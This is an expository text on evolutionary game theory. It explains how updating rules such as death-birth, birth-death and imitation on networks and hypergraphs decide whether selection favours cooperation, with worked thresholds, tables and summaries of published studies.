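Each of these network processes randomly chooses one individual to reproduce and another to be replaced by its offspring. Usually only one of these choices depends on fitness. In the standard birth-death and death-birth processes it is the choice of who reproduces, which happens first in birth-death and second in death-birth. Fitness could also affect survival, so that fitter individuals are less likely to die.

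| | Fitness affects the first choice | Fitness affects the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Birth first | Fit individuals reproduce more often and replace a random neighbour: never | A random individual reproduces and its less fit neighbours are more likely to die: b/c > k |
| Death first | Unfit individuals die more often and a random neighbour fills the site: never | A random individual dies and its neighbours compete by fitness: b/c > k |

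Whether a regular network can favour cooperation depends on which of the two choices fitness affects, not just on the order of birth and death. The second choice is always among the neighbours of the individual already chosen. If fitness affects that choice, the competitors are two steps apart, and under weak selection the calculation above applies to both processes in the right-hand column. If fitness affects the first choice, the second does not depend on fitness, and only differences between adjacent individuals matter.

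The names of the rules can hide this difference. In *Nonequivalence of updating rules in evolutionary games under high mutation rates*, Kaiping, Jacobs and colleagues (2014) use "death-birth" for the process in which unfit individuals die more often. That process never favours cooperation in the donation game on a regular network. They study well-mixed populations, where a newcomer's chance of taking over is the same whether fitness affects birth or death, as long as there are only two strategies and no mutation. But in their prisoner's dilemma with 100 players, a population starting with one cooperator took 105 steps on average to become uniform if fitness affected birth, and 11 if it affected death.

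### The transformed payoff matrix

Ohtsuki and Nowak extended the calculation to any game in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (2006). Under weak selection on a large regular network with k of at least 3, the shares of the strategies follow a replicator equation with a changed payoff matrix. If aᵢⱼ is the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, the new payoff is aᵢⱼ + hᵢⱼ, where

- birth-death and Fermi: h = (aᵢᵢ + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ − aⱼⱼ)/(k − 2)
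- death-birth: h = [(k + 1)aᵢᵢ + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ − (k + 1)aⱼⱼ]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- imitation-with-self: h = [(k + 3)aᵢᵢ + 3aᵢⱼ − 3aⱼᵢ − (k + 3)aⱼⱼ]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)].

Strategy j loses whatever strategy i gains from the adjustment, so hⱼᵢ = −hᵢⱼ, and payoffs between users of the same strategy don't change. The payoffs aᵢᵢ and aⱼⱼ appear in hᵢⱼ because each strategy mostly meets itself inside its clusters. With k = 4, they count five times as much as aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ under death-birth updating, 7/3 times as much under imitation-with-self and equally under birth-death. As k grows, h approaches zero and the dynamics approach the ordinary replicator equation.

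For the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4, h is (20 − 1 − 5)/10 = 1.4 under death-birth. This raises a cooperator's payoff against a defector from −1 to 0.4 and lowers the defector's from 5 to 3.6. Cooperating then earns 0.4 more than defecting, whether the other player cooperates (4 against 3.6) or defects (0.4 against 0), so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a harmony game on the network. Under imitation-with-self, h = 10/14 ≈ 0.71, and cooperators earn 0.29 less than defectors. Under birth-death, h = −1, and cooperators earn 2 less than defectors, compared with 1 less in the original game.

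The network can also change where strategies coexist, as in the snowdrift game from the first section, with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0.

| Population (k = 4 on the networks) | Donation game: advantage of cooperators | Snowdrift: share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | −1 | 33% |
| Death-birth | 0.4 | 70% |
| Imitation-with-self | −0.29 | 55% |
| Birth-death or Fermi | −2 | 17% |

The signs in the second column show which strategy wins, but their sizes do not show how fast it wins, because the equation leaves out a constant factor that differs between rules.

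Networks can therefore help or hinder cooperation. Ohtsuki and Nowak compare their result with simulations by Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli (2004), who found that spatial structure can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. One of the updating rules in those simulations was equivalent to pairwise copying, and the formula for that rule also predicts a reduction if the cost of clearing the road is high enough.

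In the stag hunt with payoffs 6, 1, 5 and 2, stag hunting takes over a well-mixed population only if more than half hunt stag at the start. Birth-death on a network with k = 4 leaves this threshold unchanged, since h = 0. Under death-birth and imitation-with-self, stag hunting spreads from any mixed start. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two examples of prisoner's dilemmas that are not donation games, both under death-birth with three neighbours per player. In one, cooperators and defectors coexist in equal numbers, and in the other, cooperation wins only if more than five-sevenths of players cooperate at the start.

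Readers who look up the formulas should check the labels, because some papers swap them. Roca and colleagues exchange the names of the death-birth and imitation formulas. This fits their use of "death-birth" for a rule that includes the individual's own payoff, but not the definitions in the original paper, which they cite. With k = 4 and b/c = 5, combining their formulas with the original definitions gives cooperation under imitation-with-self and defection under death-birth, the reverse of the correct result. McAvoy and Hauert's paper swaps the final formulas for death-birth and birth-death, although its derivations are correct.

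The donation game is a quick way to test a death-birth formula, because the correct formula makes the two strategies equal at b = kc. The versions in Cassese (2018), *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, and *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* pass this test.

### Small networks

The rule b/c > k applies to very large networks. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated networks of 100 or 500 individuals, with a million runs for each data point, and found that a ratio above k was necessary for cooperation but not always sufficient. The rule also worked approximately when individuals had different numbers of neighbours and k was the average, though less well on scale-free networks, where a few individuals have very many links.

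For a regular network of N individuals, the exact threshold under death-birth and weak selection is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With N = 100 and k = 4, b/c must exceed 98/23 = 4.26. With N = 20 it must exceed 6, so b = 5 and c = 1 no longer suffice. For those payoffs and k = 4, selection favours cooperation only if the network has more than 32 members. If everyone has at least half the population as neighbours, no benefit is large enough. Peter Taylor and colleagues derived the formula for especially symmetric networks, and Yu-Ting Chen proved it for all regular ones in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011).

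The formula holds for a single cooperator anywhere on the network, and for any number of cooperators placed at random. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) gives a formula for any specific arrangement. In a network of 20 with k = 4 and no triangles, the threshold is 6 for a single cooperator. Starting with two cooperators lowers it to 5.75 if they are next to each other and raises it to 6.18 if they are at least three steps apart. These differences vanish in large networks. Under birth-death updating, selection does not favour cooperation from any starting arrangement.

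### A formula for any network

When individuals have different numbers of neighbours, k no longer has a single value. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) solved the problem for all networks, including those whose links have different strengths. Their method traces strategies back through time. Under death-birth, each individual got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Two individuals must have the same strategy if their lines of descent meet and no mutation has occurred since.

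Without selection, each line is a random walk on the network. The coalescence time τᵢⱼ is the average time until walkers that start at i and j meet, when in each unit of time one of the two, picked at random, moves to a random neighbour. It is zero if i = j, and otherwise

τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ Σₖ (pᵢₖτₖⱼ + pⱼₖτᵢₖ),

where pᵢₖ is the probability of a step from i to k. There is one such linear equation for each pair, and a computer can solve them all quickly. Allen and colleagues show that τᵢⱼ also equals the expected total time during which i and j have different strategies before one strategy takes over.

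Let tₙ be the average coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step random walk that starts at an individual picked in proportion to its number of links. To gain from selection, a cooperator has to earn more than a random individual two steps away, because that is its competitor under death-birth. The cooperator pays c all the time, and its competitor pays c except during t₂, when their strategies differ. The cooperator's neighbours help it except during t₁. The competitor's neighbours are three steps from the cooperator and help except during t₃. So selection favours cooperation if b(t₃ − t₁) is larger than ct₂, and the critical ratio is

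(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

On a regular network, t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/k. For N = 100 and k = 4, these are 99, 98 and 122, and the formula again gives 98/23 = 4.26. The two-step time is shorter than the one-step time because a quarter of all two-step walks end where they started. In general this return probability is 1/k, which is where the k in the rule b/c > k comes from.

The smallest network that can favour cooperation is a line of four people. Solving the equations gives t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21, and a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, although people in the line have only 1.5 neighbours on average. On the other five connected networks of four people, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

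A star, in which everyone is linked only to a central individual, never supports cooperation at any size, because a three-step walk ends at the same places as a one-step walk, so t₃ = t₁. Joining the centres of two large stars with a single link lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 2.5. Allen and colleagues also calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. Cooperation was possible on 71% of them, and the critical ratio was always above the average number of neighbours.

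Cooperation does best when people have a few strong ties. Suppose each individual in a large network has four neighbours and may interact with one of them more than with the others. If all four ties are equally strong, the critical ratio is 4. It falls to 3 if one tie is three times as strong as each of the others, and to 1.64 if it is ten times as strong. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an "effective degree", a measure of how many neighbours an individual effectively has.

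*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) applies the method to games that change over time, and *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) applies it to updating that involves social comparison.

The critical ratio marks the point at which selection begins to help cooperation, but it doesn't measure how much a larger benefit adds, so a low ratio does not mean that cooperation spreads easily. For this reason, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) describes the ratio as only part of what matters when comparing networks. The help from selection may be tiny. On a large regular network under death-birth updating, pair approximation gives a single cooperator a chance of about 1/N + (w/2)(b − kc) of taking over, where w is the selection intensity. With N = 1,000, w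 = 0.0001, b = 5 and c = 1, this is 0.105% if k = 4 and 0.095% if k = 6, compared with 0.1% by chance alone.

### One number for the rule and the network

The critical ratio applies only to the donation game. In 2009 Corina Tarnita and colleagues showed that a single number, the structure coefficient σ, is enough for any game with two strategies under weak selection. If a and b are the payoffs of strategy A against A and B, and c and d the payoffs of B against A and B, then A does better than B if

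σa + b > c + σd.

The coefficient σ measures how much more a strategy's payoff against itself counts than its payoff against the other. It depends on the network and the updating rule (and on the mutation rate, if there is mutation) but not on the payoffs. In a well-mixed population of N individuals without mutation, σ is (N − 2)/N, which gives the condition by Antal and colleagues from the previous section. The results of Ohtsuki and colleagues for large regular networks give the other values:

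| Rule | σ | σ if k = 4 | Critical ratio if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | 1.67 | 4 |
| Imitation-with-self | (k + 3)/(k + 1) | 1.4 | 6 |
| Birth-death, Fermi | 1 | 1 | none |

To recover the critical ratio, put the payoffs of the donation game into the condition. It becomes σ(b − c) − c > b, where b and c are again the benefit and the cost, and rearranging gives

b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

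Under death-birth the right-hand side is 2k/2 = k. With σ = 1 the denominator is zero and no benefit is large enough.

The same σ applies to the choice between conventions. In the stag hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.6, best responders to average payoffs settled on hunting hare. Stag hunting does better if σ − 0.6 > 0.6, or σ > 1.2. Large networks meet this condition under death-birth if people have at most ten neighbours and under imitation-with-self if they have at most eight, but never under birth-death.

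"Better" here means that a single user of A is more likely to take over a population of B than the reverse. In the donation game under weak selection, this is equivalent to A having a takeover probability above 1/N. In other games, such as the stag hunts of the one-third rule, the two conditions can differ, and σ only shows which strategy has the higher takeover probability.

### How weak selection has to be

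The formulas are exact only in the limit where payoffs hardly matter, and their accuracy outside it varies by case. Allen and colleagues simulated networks of 100 individuals in which cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, a reduction that biologists have measured in yeast, and their critical ratio remained highly accurate. McAvoy and Hauert simulated snowdrift games under death-birth updating on a random network of 500 individuals with three neighbours each. Pair approximation predicted the average change in the number of cooperators well at a selection intensity of 0.01, apart from small systematic deviations, but not at 0.1.

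Pair approximation also has trouble with loops, which real networks contain. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) uses it for games with more than two players. The paper's simulations agreed with the approximation on random regular networks but differed systematically from it on lattices, where many short loops connect the same individuals.

For stronger selection, there may be no general formula. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide which strategy wins on an arbitrary network at arbitrary selection intensity. Most computer scientists think P ≠ NP.

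Strong selection can also change the kind of effect a network has. In the transformed matrix, h depends on S and T only through S − T. Under death-birth with k = 4, a stag hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.5 therefore receives the same boost, 0.4, as a snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5. Roca and colleagues point out that simulations with strong selection often show opposite effects of the network on these two games. When they lowered the selection intensity of the Fermi rule from 10 to 0.01 on lattices with eight neighbours, the network's effects became weaker and more similar across the two games. The result "never" for the Fermi rule also holds only under weak selection. Under strong selection, cooperators can survive on lattices with this rule.

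## Varying the order of events and the information people use

Death-birth updating can favour cooperation on a regular network and birth-death updating cannot, but few real populations follow either rule strictly. Some individuals are displaced by a neighbour, and others die and leave a vacancy. People also differ in how many neighbours they look at and how much weight they give their own success. Several models therefore replace the choice between rules with a continuous parameter and calculate the critical benefit-to-cost ratio for each value.

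### Mixing death-birth and birth-death

*Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) describes a model in which each step follows death-birth with probability δ and birth-death with probability 1 − δ. The threshold for the donation game follows from the payoff gaps in the previous section. A cooperator earns b − kc more than a defector when the two compete as neighbours of an empty site, and kc less when they are adjacent.

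It remains to find how much each gap counts per step. Two different neighbours of the same individual use different strategies k/(k − 1) times as often as two adjacent individuals do. But two random draws from k neighbours give two different individuals only (k − 1)/k of the time, and the two factors cancel. The gaps therefore count in proportion to how often each rule applies, and selection favours cooperation if

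δ(b − kc) + (1 − δ)(−kc) > 0, or b/c > k/δ.

With k = 4, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 4 if every step is death-birth, 8 if half the steps are, and 40 if one in ten is. For b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation is therefore favored only if the share of death-birth steps, δ, exceeds 0.8.

Solving the critical-ratio formula for the structure coefficient σ gives σ = (k + δ)/(k − δ), which also applies to other games. In the stag hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.6, stag hunting does better if σ is above 1.2, which means δ is above k/11. With four neighbours, it is enough for 37% of steps to be death-birth.

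Zukewich and colleagues conclude that only pure birth-death updating differs in kind from the other mixtures, so results that depend on it may not be robust. They attribute the difference to competition among relatives. A cooperator makes its neighbours fitter, and under birth-death fitter neighbours replace it more often, which exactly cancels the advantage of living among other cooperators. The argument is sound, but the threshold for favouring cooperation in the other mixtures can be too high to reach in practice. At δ = 0.01 and k = 4, the benefit a cooperator provides would have to be 400 times its cost.

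They also find that under weak selection, no mixture makes a regular network worse for cooperation than a well-mixed population in any social dilemma. They judge this by which strategy has the higher chance of taking over. The result is therefore compatible with the snowdrift game of the previous section, where birth-death lowered the share of cooperators from 33% to 17%, because defection has the higher chance in both cases.

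A value for δ could come from ecology. Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, use a model in which natural deaths leave vacancies for neighbours to fill, while births push out a neighbour. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixed updating in structured populations* that this amounts to δ = (death rate)/(death rate + average fitness). With average fitness near 1, δ exceeds 0.8 only if the natural death rate is above 4, which means that natural death creates more than four vacancies for each one created by a birth.

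### Newcomers with a fixed fitness

Brewster and colleagues proved general theorems about the same mixture, but only for the case where newcomers have a constant fitness r regardless of their neighbours and everybody else has fitness 1. Their results therefore do not cover games.

If r = 1, payoffs play no part, and a newcomer at a random position takes over with probability 1/N on every network and for every δ. For a newcomer at a particular position, the probability depends on its number of neighbours. Under pure birth-death it is proportional to 1/(number of neighbours), because each neighbour's offspring may replace the newcomer. Under pure death-birth it is proportional to the number of neighbours, because each neighbour that dies leaves a vacancy the newcomer's offspring may fill. On a star of ten individuals, a newcomer at the centre takes over with probability 1.2% under birth-death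 and 50% under death-birth.

At δ = 1/2, a newcomer's chance of taking over is exactly 1/N from every position on every network. Across any link between a newcomer and a resident, the average change in the number of newcomers under birth-death is equal and opposite to the change under death-birth, so the expected number of newcomers stays constant under an even mixture. The even mixture can also give a newcomer a better chance than either pure rule. *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a network of five individuals in which a newcomer at one position takes over with probability 6/31 under birth-death, 1/6 under death-birth and 1/5 under the even mixture.

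The theorems also limit how long a takeover lasts on average. At δ = 1/2, a neutral newcomer that takes over needs at most N⁵/4 steps, or 25,000 in a population of ten. If the newcomer has an advantage, the limit is N⁵r/(r − 1). For other values of δ, Brewster and colleagues prove a limit that also grows as a power of N, provided that r exceeds the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest number of neighbours. This result covers most large random networks, where these two numbers are nearly equal.

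On a regular network, δ makes little difference to such newcomers. On a ring of ten, their formulas give a newcomer with a 10% advantage a 14.8% chance of taking over under birth-death updating and 14.1% under death-birth. In the donation game on a regular network, however, whether selection favours cooperation depends on δ, because an individual's fitness depends on its neighbours' strategies.

### Own payoff and the number of neighbours consulted

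Death-birth and the Fermi rule also use different information. Under death-birth, an individual uses every neighbour's payoff but not its own, while under the Fermi rule it uses its own payoff and one neighbour's. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that includes both rules as special cases.

A random individual i looks at s of its k neighbours, chosen afresh each time, and copies neighbour j among them with probability

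(1 − θ)fⱼ/[(1 − θ)(sum of f over the s neighbours) + θsfᵢ].

Otherwise it keeps its strategy. The weight on its own payoff is θ, where 0 ≤ θ < 1. Dividing through by 1 − θ shows that its own fitness counts as much as that of *a* neighbours, where *a* = θs/(1 − θ).

With s = k and θ = 0, the rule is death-birth. With s = k and θ = 1/(k + 1), a = 1 and the rule is imitation-with-self. With s = 1 and θ = 1/2, the formula becomes fⱼ/(fᵢ + fⱼ), which is the Fermi rule if fitness is exponential in payoff. With s = 1 and θ = 0, people copy whomever they look at, regardless of payoff.

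The defector in the second section's example becomes a cooperator with probability 0.5 under death-birth updating and 0.42 under imitation-with-self. The probability falls to 0.28 if the defector consults all four neighbours at θ = 1/2, and is 0.47 if it ignores its own payoff and consults two neighbours chosen at random.

To find the critical ratio, weigh the two kinds of contest again. A given neighbour is in the sample with probability s/k, and a cooperator competes with an adjacent individual in two ways, once when it revises and once when the other does. Contests between adjacent individuals therefore have weight 2θs/k. Once one neighbour is in the sample, a given second one is there with probability (s − 1)/(k − 1), so contests between two neighbours of the same individual have weight (1 − θ)(s − 1)/(k − 1). With the gaps −kc and b − kc, the threshold in a large population becomes

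(b/c)* = k + 2a(k − 1)/(s − 1).

| Neighbours consulted (k = 4) | Own payoff ignored (θ = 0) | Own payoff counts as one neighbour's (a = 1) | Half the weight on own payoff (θ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | payoffs have no effect | never | never |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) needed for selection to favour cooperation rises when people give weight to their own payoff and falls when they consult more neighbours. With b = 5 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation among people who consult all four neighbours only if they give their own payoff a weight of at most one ninth. If they ignore their own payoff, the threshold is the same for any sample of two or more neighbours, but the sample size still affects the strength of selection. The formulas of Wang, Zhou and colleagues imply that when people consult two of four neighbours, selection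 favours a cooperator only two thirds as strongly as under death-birth updating.

Small populations have higher thresholds. With N = 100, k = 4, s = 2 and a = 1, the exact threshold is 11.5 instead of 10. For s = 1 and θ = 1/2 the formula gives 1 − N, which is negative, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Selection would instead favour spite, in which an individual gives up c of its own payoff to harm its neighbours by more than (N − 1)c.

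Cooperation generally does worse when the sample size varies between people, unless everybody ignores their own payoff. Wang, Zhou and colleagues simulated 100 people with five neighbours each, who consulted three of them on average. With a = 1, the thresholds for samples of 2, 3 and 4 are 13, 9 and 7.7, so someone who consults one neighbour fewer harms cooperation more than someone who consults one more helps it.

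The model also covers the public goods game, in which each cooperator in a group contributes c to a pool, and all members share the pool equally after it is multiplied by r. The game is a dilemma if r is smaller than the group size, since each cooperator then gets back less than c from its own contribution. Every individual organises a game with all its k neighbours, so groups have k + 1 members.

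Here Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that the effects reverse if few of an individual's neighbours are neighbours of each other. More weight on one's own payoff and a smaller sample then lower the critical r. By their formula, this can happen in a network of 100 only if everyone has at least 14 neighbours. Even then, the critical r is above the group size whatever θ and s are, so contributors already get back more than they put in. When r is below the group size and contributing is a real dilemma, less attention to one's own payoff is better for cooperation in this model too.

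### Individuals who each have their own rule

Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, gives every individual i its own weight θᵢ and sample size sᵢ. The copying formula stays the same with these values in it. Cooperation does better than defection if cooperators, on average over random drift, come out ahead in a weighted sum of payoff comparisons. A comparison with an adjacent individual j has weight

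(1 − θᵢ)(θᵢ + θⱼ),

and a comparison with another neighbour of j has weight

(1 − θᵢ)(1 − θⱼ) × kⱼ(sⱼ − 1)/[sⱼ(kⱼ − 1)],

where kⱼ is the number of neighbours of j. If everybody is alike, the ratio of these weights is the same as in the 2023 model.

The last factor suggests that individuals with more neighbours should consult more of them. For somebody with two neighbours, the factor reaches its maximum of 1 when they consult both. For a hub with 50 neighbours, it is only 0.51 when the hub consults two, and reaches 0.92 at about ten. Wang found that on scale-free networks, for a fixed total amount of information, cooperation does best if sample sizes rise with the number of neighbours. The worst allocation raises the threshold for cooperation and can favour spite. On a regular network, the differences were small and equal samples were best.

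θ has a less simple effect on scale-free networks, where the threshold first rises and then falls as hubs put more weight on their own payoff. When low-degree individuals also have high weights, hubs that put a very high weight on their own payoff can be better for cooperation than hubs that ignore it, contrary to the result for regular networks. On a regular network, it made no difference how Wang distributed the weights.

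A likely reason is that θ adds contests between adjacent individuals and also makes individuals change strategy less often, since one whose payoff equals that of the neighbours it consults keeps its strategy with probability θ. Slower revision by hubs helps cooperation by itself. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, kept death-birth copying and changed only how often each individual revises. With equal rates, a scale-free network had the highest critical ratio of the four kinds of network they compared, and a lattice had the lowest. When they made each individual's rate inversely proportional to its number of neighbours, the order reversed and the critical ratio for the scale-free network fell below the average number of neighbours. A hub that becomes a cooperator then stays one long enough for its neighbours to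 copy it, and their help raises its payoff. The critical ratio still has the form t₂/(t₃ − t₁) from the previous section, and the revision rates affect it through the coalescence times.

Wang also lets the weight depend on the strategy. Under weak selection, cooperators then do better whenever their weight is larger than the defectors', and the game hardly matters. If cooperators have θ = 0.3 and defectors 0.2 on a regular network of 100, cooperators switch at 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 times the rate of defectors even without any payoffs, so a single cooperator takes over with probability 12.5% instead of 1%. Wang links this to morality as a foundation of cooperation. But any strategy with more stubborn users would spread in the same way, including defection, so the result does little to explain why cooperators should be the stubborn ones.

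Wang's evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. Wang built a network of 464,853 developers from one week of activity in February 2025 and measured cooperation by their work on other people's projects the following day. A developer counted as informed if they had reviewed or bookmarked work by a direct collaborator that day. The proxy for θ combined the consistency of a developer's behaviour with how often they rejected changes proposed by outsiders.

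Among the collaborators of 23,243 hubs, the average cooperation score around uninformed hubs was 0.327 when θ was low and 0.375 when it was high. Around informed hubs, it was 0.444 when θ was low and 0.544 when it was high. In regressions that compared hubs within the same project owner's space and controlled for connections and activity, only θ remained a reliable predictor.

Wang calls this a validation of the model, which is too strong. The data do not show anyone copying a strategy because it had a high payoff, and a programmer who rejects outsiders' changes may have reasons unrelated to payoff. The pattern fits the model, but it could also arise because consistent maintainers attract helpful collaborators.

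### Copying across groups

On a hypergraph, a link can join more than two people, so each link is a group. A person who belongs to several groups can choose whom to consult in more ways than on an ordinary network. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes these choices with two numbers, s and q. A person revising their strategy picks s of their groups at random, then q other members from each, and copies one of these sq people with probability proportional to fitness, ignoring their own payoff.

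For large hypergraphs in which everybody belongs to k groups of m members, Lin and colleagues used pair approximation under weak selection to derive a condition for any social dilemma. The updating rule enters it only through

D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1),

the probability that two of the people consulted come from different groups, which they call information diversity. In the public goods game the critical factor is

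r* = m(k − 1)/k + m/(kη), with η = 1 + k(m − 1)/[(1/D − 1)(k − 1)(m − 1) + 1],

and η = 1 when D = 0. The table gives r* for six groups of four, where the game is a dilemma if r is below 4.

| Groups sampled (s) | People per group (q) | D | Critical r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.47 |
| 6 | 3 (everybody) | 0.88 | 3.43 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 3.37 |

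Sampling two role models from different groups favours cooperation more than sampling all 18 fellow members. A cooperator and a defector sampled from the same group also play each other in that group, so the defector gets a share of the cooperator's contribution. Role models from different groups are two steps apart, as under death-birth updating. On an ordinary network, a person forms a separate group of two with each neighbour, so D is always 1 for samples of at least two, which is why the sample size did not affect the threshold in the first column of the earlier table.

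If the individual also counts itself as a role model, the denominator of D becomes sq + 1, and the critical r for one person from each of two groups rises from 3.37 to 3.76. Lin and colleagues proved that a rule with higher D favours cooperation in every dilemma where a rule with lower D does, and in some others. The proof requires groups of equal size and equal membership, but their simulations gave the same result on irregular hypergraphs, including one built from the membership of US Senate committees. In a multiplayer snowdrift game, some hypergraphs were worse for cooperation than an unstructured population when D was low and better when D was high.

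The framework leaves out rules based on a whole group's fitness. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared five rules for the public goods game. The threshold for cooperation was lowest when people chose a group with probability proportional to its average fitness and then copied a random member. Choosing a group at random and then favouring its fittest members never helped cooperation, which agrees with the first row of the table.

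### Reporting a rule so that others can reproduce its threshold

Updating rules that all fit a description such as "people copy fitter neighbours" can have very different thresholds. The figures below are for the donation game on a large regular network with k = 4.

| Detail | Critical ratio on one reading | Critical ratio on another |
|---|---|---|
| A mixing probability of 0.8 | 5, if it is the probability of death-birth | 20, if it is the probability of birth-death |
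| Death first, and fitness affects | who fills the site: 4 | who dies: never |
| A weight of 0.5 on one's own payoff, all four neighbours consulted | 12, if it is half the total weight | 5, if it is half of one neighbour's weight |
| Own payoff counts as one neighbour's | 6, with four consulted | 10, with two consulted |

The first row is easy to misread because one of the two papers by Brewster and colleagues uses a letter for the probability of death-birth, and the other uses the same letter for the probability of birth-death. *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes* (Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel, 2015) shows that the distinction in the second row also matters for newcomers with constant fitness. By a well-known theorem, these newcomers have the same chance of takeover on any regular network as in a well-mixed population. Under death-birth, the theorem holds only if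 newcomers differ in their death rate and not in their birth rate.

The modeller also has to state the population size, whether payoffs are totals or averages over neighbours, how payoff becomes fitness, and where the first cooperator appears. On irregular networks, the modeller also has to state how many neighbours each person consults and how often each person revises their strategy. The algorithm published by Lin and colleagues is a good example, specifying how payoffs are averaged over groups, the order of the random draws, exponential fitness, and ten million runs for each value of r. Their simulations use a selection intensity of 0.01.

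Different updating rules can have the same threshold, so matching a threshold does not establish which rule produced it. Sampling two people from each of four groups and sampling three from each of five groups both give D = 6/7 and the same critical r. On a regular network with k = 4, imitation-with-self and a mixture of two thirds death-birth and one third birth-death both have a critical ratio of 6. Comparing takeover times, or takeover probabilities at stronger selection, can help distinguish such rules.

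## Simulating rules on networks when payoffs matter strongly

The network formulas in the last two sections hold when payoffs barely affect who gets copied. When payoffs matter strongly, the outcome depends on how the strategies are arranged on the network, and researchers usually have to simulate it. The updating rule then matters so much that two well-known papers reached opposite conclusions about lattices, mostly because they used different rules.

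### The procedure

In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) simulate 10,000 individuals on a network, a random half of whom start as cooperators. In each step, everyone plays once with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. All individuals then update their strategies simultaneously, and their payoffs reset to zero. After 10,000 steps, the authors record the share of cooperators, averaged over the last 1,000 steps if both strategies are still present. The result for each game is the average of 100 runs, each with a new random start.

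The simulations covered 1,681 games, with S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. These values include all four games from the first section. Each combination of rule and network takes about 17 trillion revisions.

The regular lattices had four, six or eight neighbours per individual, and their borders wrapped around so that nobody had fewer. A lattice limits people to a few partners, and it may also make those partners neighbours of each other. Comparing lattices only with a well-mixed population would not have separated these two effects, so Roca and colleagues also simulated random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours as on the lattice.

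For one-by-one updating, the program picks a random individual, calculates its payoff and its neighbours' payoffs from the current strategies, and lets only that individual revise its strategy. One step consists of 10,000 such revisions, so running times are comparable.

### Two results that seemed to conflict

In 1992 Nowak and May simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice where each player had eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 1, the temptation payoff T was between 1 and 2, and the other two payoffs were practically 0. Cooperation would die out in a well-mixed population for any T in this range, but on the lattice cooperators survived in clusters. The paper became the standard evidence that spatial structure helps cooperation.

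Hauert and Doebeli (2004) simulated snowdrift games with S = 2 − T, in which the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population settles at 2 − T. Placing the players on a lattice raised this share when T was close to 1 and lowered it otherwise. The decrease was surprising because snowdrift is a milder dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma. Hauert and Doebeli argued that the snowdrift payoffs prevent cooperators from forming compact clusters.

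Roca and colleagues doubted this explanation because the two games merge at S = 0, and games with almost the same payoffs should not behave in opposite ways. Nowak and May had used unconditional imitation, while Hauert and Doebeli had used proportional imitation. When Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules, the effect of the lattice depended on T in much the same way in the two games. Under unconditional imitation the lattice helped cooperation up to T ≈ 1.7, and under proportional imitation only up to T ≈ 1.15. In a snowdrift game with T = 1.5, for example, half of a well-mixed population cooperates, and the lattice raises this share under unconditional imitation but lowers it under proportional imitation.

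Other simulations gave similar results. Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had already found in 1996, using unconditional imitation, that a lattice helps cooperation in a game equivalent to snowdrift. In a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 1.10, *Cooperation on the monte carlo rule Prison's dilemma game on the grid* (2019) reports far more cooperation under unconditional imitation than under proportional imitation or the Fermi rule.

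### Why straight borders matter under one rule

On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours, a straight border can separate a cooperating half from a defecting half. A cooperator at the border has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours and earns 5 + 3S, while a defector there has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T.

Under unconditional imitation, all border defectors copy the cooperators opposite them if 5 + 3S > 3T, that is, if T − S < 5/3. The border then advances one row per step. If T − S > 5/3, the border stands still. It does not retreat, because each border cooperator also has cooperating neighbours behind it that earn 8, while border defectors earn at most 6 for T up to 2. With six neighbours, the border advances if T − S < 2.

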